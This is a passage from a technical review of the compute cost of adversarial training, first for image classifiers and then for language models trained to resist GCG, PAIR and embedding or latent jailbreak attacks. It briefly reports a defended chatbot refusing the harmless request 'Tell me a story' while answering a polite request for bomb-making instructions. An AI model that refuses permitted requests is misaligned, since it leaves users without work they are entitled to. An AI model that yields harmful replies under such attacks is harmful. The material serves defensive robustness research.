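The defense multiplied the number of attack steps by 2.5 for Δ²LLaVA and by 1.2 for ordinary LLaVA. Most of Δ²LLaVA's gain came from adding the instruction and description at all. Increasing the repetitions from one to five added only a quarter more steps, which is within the uncertainty of 12 cases. When the perturbation was capped at 16/255, the FARE version also improved, from 18.8 steps to 27.2, so light adversarial training can be enough against a weaker attack.

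Another test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool a different set of models. Asking the model to describe the image before answering raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for ordinary LLaVA, 9.5 for the FARE version and 11 for Δ²LLaVA. The first two gains differ by only six images. Two much larger models (72 and 90 billion parameters) without adversarial training gained 5 and 0.5 points on a harder version of the task, so size alone evidently did not make the extra compute useful.

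A small amount of adversarial training may be enough to make longer reasoning much more effective. Longer reasoning helped the 20-billion-parameter InternVL model much more after its image encoder was fine-tuned, and the main checkpoint had trained on about 108,000 adversarial examples, each made with two PGD steps. Some other fine-tuning settings gave higher robustness at first but little further gain from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the benefit in those cases, so the two defenses can partly replace each other as well as add to each other.

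Results reported in attack steps and reasoning tokens, rather than total FLOPs, don't show which mix of training and inference compute gives the most protection for a given budget. A developer runs adversarial training once, but longer reasoning adds compute to every request, including harmless ones.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, provided the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers can access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. Repeating part of the prompt, as in the LLaVA experiment, avoids this problem because it adds no visible reasoning.

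## Cheaper adversarial training methods and how they fare on larger models

Developers can also reduce the compute that adversarial training itself takes. For a given level of robustness, that compute is a product of three numbers:

$$C = (\text{adversarial examples}) \times (\text{passes per example}) \times (\text{FLOPs per pass})$$

Most of the cheaper methods shorten the attack, which reduces the number of passes through the model. If a method needs a tenth of the passes at every model size, it uses a tenth of the compute, but compute still grows with size at the same rate. On the Spam task, where Canale found that compute grew as $N^{0.60}$, a model ten times larger would still need about four times as much compute. At that exponent, though, a tenfold saving would let a developer train a model 46 times larger to the same target with the original amount of compute.

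The exponent changes only if the reduction in compute depends on model size. If the reduction factor halved with every tenfold increase in size, the exponent would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. This could happen if larger models needed longer attacks than a low-compute method provides, or if they learned less from its weaker examples.

### Free and fast training for images

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training computes two gradients in each backward pass, one for the weights and one for the pixels. It uses the first to update the weights and the second to update the alteration to the images. It does this m times on each batch before moving to the next. Each repeat takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so if the algorithm also makes m times fewer passes over the dataset, the total is about the same as for ordinary training. The drawback is that the network trains on the same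 images m times in a row.

"Fast" training, from *Fast is better than free*, uses new images for each update and takes only one attack step. It changes every pixel by a random amount within the cap of 8/255, moves each pixel by 10/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the total change to the cap. Training on an example with k attack steps takes 2k + 3 forward passes, so one step takes 5 and ten steps take 23, or 4.6 times as many.

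Neither count depends on the size of the network. The saving carries over to larger models only if such weak attacks are enough to train them, and one-step training can fail abruptly.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Too large an attack step, a lack of random initialization, and some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs make it more likely.

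*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a typical case, in which an 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Around epoch 13, its test accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. The same collapse occurred with a different one-step attack.

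One-step attacks work only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the step. Suppose the loss is 1.0 on the clean image, rises to 3.0 when the pixels have moved by 4/255, and falls to 0.5 at 8/255. A full step lands at 8/255 and produces an easy example, so the network appears robust but isn't trained on the peak. PGD finds the peak by taking smaller steps of 2/255.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) traced the collapse to this kind of local curvature. The collapse occurred even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and in an extreme case a single filter caused the curvature. The paper also found that random starts do not reliably prevent the collapse and help mainly by making the alteration smaller. With the settings above, the average change to a pixel is about 6.9/255 instead of 8/255.

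He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, explain the collapse differently. In their account, a one-step attack leaves a signature in the image, and the network learns to recognize it. Some channels specialize in the signature and become dominant, while those that respond to the image's content weaken. The network then fails on any image without the signature. They extended the finding to multi-step training, so a few extra steps may not always prevent the collapse.

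The simplest remedy is to test a small batch of training images with PGD during training and stop when accuracy collapses. This saves the last good version of the network but ends the run early. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at nearby points. The penalty keeps the loss close to linear within the cap, but it requires differentiating a gradient, which takes extra compute.

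There is little evidence on how the risk depends on width, depth or architecture. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, leave pixels with very small gradients unchanged during the attack. They had to leave a larger share of pixels unchanged for a WideResNet-34-10 than for an 18-layer network, and suspect that wider networks are more vulnerable because they have more filters. That would fit the signature explanation, since some filters are more likely to specialize when there are more of them. But the two networks differ in both width and depth, and a one-layer network also collapsed, so small networks are at risk too.

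The main evidence for vision transformers comes from AdvXL, which found that one-step pretraining before fine-tuning worked for the smaller models but did not try it on the two largest. If larger networks need a second step, each example takes 7 forward passes instead of 5, and the saving over ten-step training falls from 4.6 times to 3.3 times.

### How the fast methods compare today

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 fast methods in one codebase and trained them all for 100 epochs without extra data. They ran each method three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64×64-pixel images. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods.

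| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 minutes | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet minutes | Tiny-ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 | 4.6 GB |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 | 17.0% | 476 | 4.5 GB |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 44 | 19.6% | 187 | 18.6 GB |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 | 10.2% | 255 | 6.6 GB |
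| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 | 4.6 GB |
| Fast, with random starts | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 | 4.6 GB |
| Free | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 | 4.6 GB |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 | 6.8 GB |

The best fast methods almost match multi-step training in about 40% of the time. LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent collapse, is within half a point of PGD with weight averaging on all three datasets. Pan and Yao also say in their summary that one-step methods can beat plain PGD, but this comparison favors the fast methods because plain PGD lacks weight averaging. They say that every method uses weight averaging, yet they list PGD both with and without it, and PGD scores six points lower on CIFAR-10 without it.

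The original methods are now less accurate than newer ones. Free training is 6 points behind PGD with weight averaging on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and on Tiny-ImageNet, the harder dataset, that gap is almost a third of the accuracy. N-FGSM uses more random noise than the original fast method, takes about as long, and scores 4.7 points higher on CIFAR-10.

Some savings disappear on larger images. GradAlign takes 20% less time than PGD on CIFAR-10 but 26% more on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information gathered earlier in training, and its memory use rises from 2.5 GB on CIFAR-10 to 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures suggest that the method stores a starting point for every training image. If so, it would be of little use in runs like those of Bartoldson and colleagues, where most networks saw each image only once.

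Stability can also change with the task. NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would be consistent with two runs at about 47% and one near 3%. Its average under 50-step PGD was 47.2% with a much smaller spread, so testing with PGD alone can miss most of a collapse.

The benchmark uses only 18-layer networks, so it shows that fast methods work at one small size but not whether they still save compute on larger ones.

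Another way to save time is to start the attacks later. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the network normally at first and then switch to adversarial training, which cuts training compute by 8 to 25%. With ten-step attacks, an ordinary epoch takes about an eighth as much compute as an adversarial one, so roughly 9 to 29% of the epochs would have to be ordinary to save that much. This calculation is the same at every model size. When a pretrained language model is trained adversarially, its pretraining already serves as the ordinary phase.

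### Adding noise and filters before the network

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, keep the usual ten-step training but alter each image before it enters the network. They add random noise to every pixel, then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbors, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in color, so it smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Ten filter passes use about 0.2% as much compute as a forward pass through the smallest of their WideResNets.

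The noise in these networks differs every time they run, so a gradient from a single run is unreliable, and standard AutoAttack can overstate robustness. A stronger version averages the gradient over several runs. A small network with the best noise-and-filter setting but no adversarial training kept 47.3% accuracy under an ordinary multi-step attack, almost as much as a network with fast adversarial training (48.1%). Under an averaging attack, it kept only 30.8%, while the network with fast adversarial training kept 40.3%.

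Combined with adversarial training, the largest network reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, above Bartoldson and colleagues' record of 73.71%. The averaging version of AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy to 73.00%.

Stalder and colleagues report matching the accuracy of rival models with 2 to 8 times less compute. They fitted a line to the results of earlier methods, with accuracy in percent:

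$$\text{accuracy} = 4.21\,\log(\text{FLOPs}) - 14.98$$

Their own networks gave a slope of 3.25 and an intercept of 8.53. The 2-to-8-fold saving is based on standard AutoAttack scores and a natural logarithm, although the constants match the measured accuracies only in base 10. The next table uses base 10 and the averaging attack's scores. Its last column compares the compute the fitted line predicts earlier methods would need for the same score with the compute actually used.

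| Network | Training FLOPs | Standard AutoAttack | Averaging AutoAttack | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | $9 \times 10^{17}$ | 67.2% | 62.4% | 2.6 times |
| WideResNet-28-10, lighter filtering | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | 68.6% | 63.7% | none |
| WideResNet-28-10, heavier filtering | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | 69.6% | 67.2% | 6 times |
| WideResNet-28-10, longer training | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | 73.1% | 70.9% | 7 times |
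| WideResNet-82-12 | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 74.3% | 73.0% | 4 times |

The corrected savings happen to fall mostly in the range the paper reports. They show no steady trend with network size and depend more on the amount of filtering, though each figure comes from one run.

Under standard AutoAttack, the two fitted lines converge as accuracy rises and meet at about 88%, where the saving would vanish. The slopes are uncertain enough that the lines could be nearly parallel, but Stalder and colleagues report diminishing returns for large networks with long training. They suggest that such networks may learn transformations similar to the preprocessor's by themselves, in which case the preprocessor only speeds up that learning. They also suspect that some of the gain comes from obstructing the attack's gradients, though accuracy still improved under an attack they designed to avoid that problem.

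### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

Adversarial training of language models with GCG spends nearly all its compute on the search for suffixes, because GCG runs the model on many candidates. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024, trains chatbots to refuse harmful requests that have GCG suffixes attached. Building one of its adversarial examples from scratch takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes.

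Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search by attacking the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before its first layer. An embedding can move by any amount in any direction, so the attack can follow the gradient directly, as PGD does with pixels. It adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the prompt, with the length of $\delta_i$ capped at $\epsilon$, and repeats

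$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where $f(\hat y \mid x + \delta)$ is the probability of a harmful reply $\hat y$ to the altered prompt. Ten steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes. Training then makes a refusal more likely under the attack and the harmful reply less likely. In one version of the method, CAT, the model also trains on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. A second version, CAPO, keeps it close to the original model instead.

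The altered embeddings usually don't match any real token, so no user could type them. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the training also protects against text attacks. Across versions of Gemma, a small model, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without attacks did not make it more robust. After CAT, the PAIR attack succeeded against the chatbot Zephyr 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the R2D2 version. These tests used only 40 harmful requests.

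Xhonneux and colleagues report using 299 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2. Their figures for CAPO show where the reduction comes from.

| | R2D2 | CAPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to build one new adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 129 |
| Training examples (batches × batch size) | 512,000 | 23,040 | 22 |
| Average passes per training example | 324 | 24 | 13 |
| Total passes | 166 million | 0.55 million | 300 |

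Attacks on embeddings take 129 times fewer passes than R2D2's attacks, but R2D2 reuses each suffix over several updates, so the difference per training example is only 13-fold. The rest of CAPO's 299-fold saving, a factor of 22, comes from training on fewer examples. Nobody tested R2D2 with CAPO's number of examples or trained both methods to the same level of robustness, so the attack may account for only a small part of the saving. The paper lists an even lower total for CAT, 234,000 passes, but CAT's 780 batches of 64 examples would need about a million passes for the attacks alone.

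A one-step version of CAPO was about as robust as the ten-step version, with slightly worse general performance. Similar shortcuts can cause catastrophic overfitting in image networks, so this one would need separate testing on larger models.

Making a model more robust can also make it less useful. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because it had learned to reject requests phrased as commands, but it answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests.

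The models in these experiments had 2 to 7 billion parameters, but they came from different families and the cap on the attack varied between them, so the results cannot establish a trend with size. Xhonneux and colleagues did not have enough compute to try a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Attacking hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the model. It treats the model as two parts, $f$, which turns text into hidden activations, and $g$, which turns those activations into a reply. The attack adds $\delta$ to the activations between them. In the targeted version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attack makes a harmful reply $\tilde y$ as likely as possible, and training then makes a refusal $y$ more likely under that attack:

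$$\min_{\delta}\, L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big), \qquad \min_{\theta}\, L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The method combines simultaneous attacks on four layers with embedding attacks. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 3.9% with refusal training alone to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 14.3% to 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

On Llama-2-7B, the method needed 9 times as many passes as refusal training without attacks, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. The method therefore used 729 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. This is because GPUs can process many GCG candidates in parallel, while the steps of a latent attack must run one after another. Comparing passes therefore overstated the reduction in GPU hours by a factor of about 20.

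### A low-rank method at three model sizes

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) further reduced the compute needed for latent training and tested their method at three model sizes. They used the tasks and much of the setup from Howe and colleagues' classifier experiments.

Their method freezes the original model and trains only a small correction to its activations at one layer. For an activation vector $h$, the corrected vector is

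$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ selects 64 directions. The correction replaces $Rh$, the position of $h$ along those directions, with $Wh + b$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number of trained parameters is equal to only 0.0066% of the model's parameter count. The correction needs most of that capacity, since GCG succeeded 56% of the time with 32 directions, compared with 15% with 64.

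The method also computes attacks on a surrogate, a smaller copy of the model made by removing the quarter of its feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss. These attacks still work well on the full model, but removing half the neurons made training almost useless. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG attacks succeeded 26% of the time after training with no neurons removed from the surrogate, 33% with a quarter removed, and 89% with half removed.

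The table gives results for film reviews. A step means training on one example of 512 tokens, and the test attack is ten iterations of GCG.

| | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent training, trillion FLOPs per step | 28.6 | 66.4 | 167.0 |
| Low-rank method, trillion FLOPs per step | 19.6 | 39.2 | 139.8 |
| **Saving** | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| Attack success after R2D2 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
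| Attack success after CAT | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Attack success after latent training | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Attack success after the low-rank method | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The average saving is 29.6%, but models of every size are less robust. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeed 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full latent training. Each rate comes from only 100 examples, and the attacks used ten GCG iterations, a weak test compared with the 128 that Howe and colleagues used.

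The smaller saving at 8 billion parameters is more likely due to the surrogate than to the method working less well on larger models. He, Lin and colleagues' formulas reproduce the figure of 139.8 only if the surrogate keeps all its neurons. If a quarter were removed, as for the other two models, the saving would be about 29%. Compute per step would then grow almost exactly in proportion to model size for both methods, so the low-rank method would give a constant-factor saving.

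With a surrogate of fixed size, the compute for the attack would no longer grow with the model. But the attack takes only about two thirds of the compute in latent training, and the remaining third would still grow in proportion to $N$ for every example.

The memory saving may matter more in practice than the estimated saving in FLOPs. The low-rank method used 57% less memory than latent training on Pythia-1.4B and 74% less on Qwen2.5-3B. Measured training time fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen, so much of the estimated FLOP saving on the larger model did not translate into faster training.

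R2D2's results get worse here as models get larger, while latent training's improve. This is weak evidence about scaling, because the three models come from different families and R2D2 was run for a different number of rounds on each. R2D2's reported compute per step also rises elevenfold between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, far more than the difference in size would explain.

Training on latent attacks does not always protect a model as well as training on token attacks. On PasswordMatch, where prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, GCG succeeded against Pythia-1.4B 88% of the time after latent training, 52% after the low-rank method, and 4% after R2D2. He, Lin and colleagues suspect that latent training prepares a model poorly for suffixes almost as long as the prompt.

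They report compute per step but not how many steps each method needs to reach a fixed attack success rate. Canale's finding that larger models need fewer examples, with the number falling as $N^{-0.42}$ on Spam, comes only from models trained against GCG. If the number fell more slowly with latent attacks, the compute needed would grow faster with model size, and the compute advantage over GCG would shrink. No one has yet trained one model family at many sizes with latent attacks to test this.
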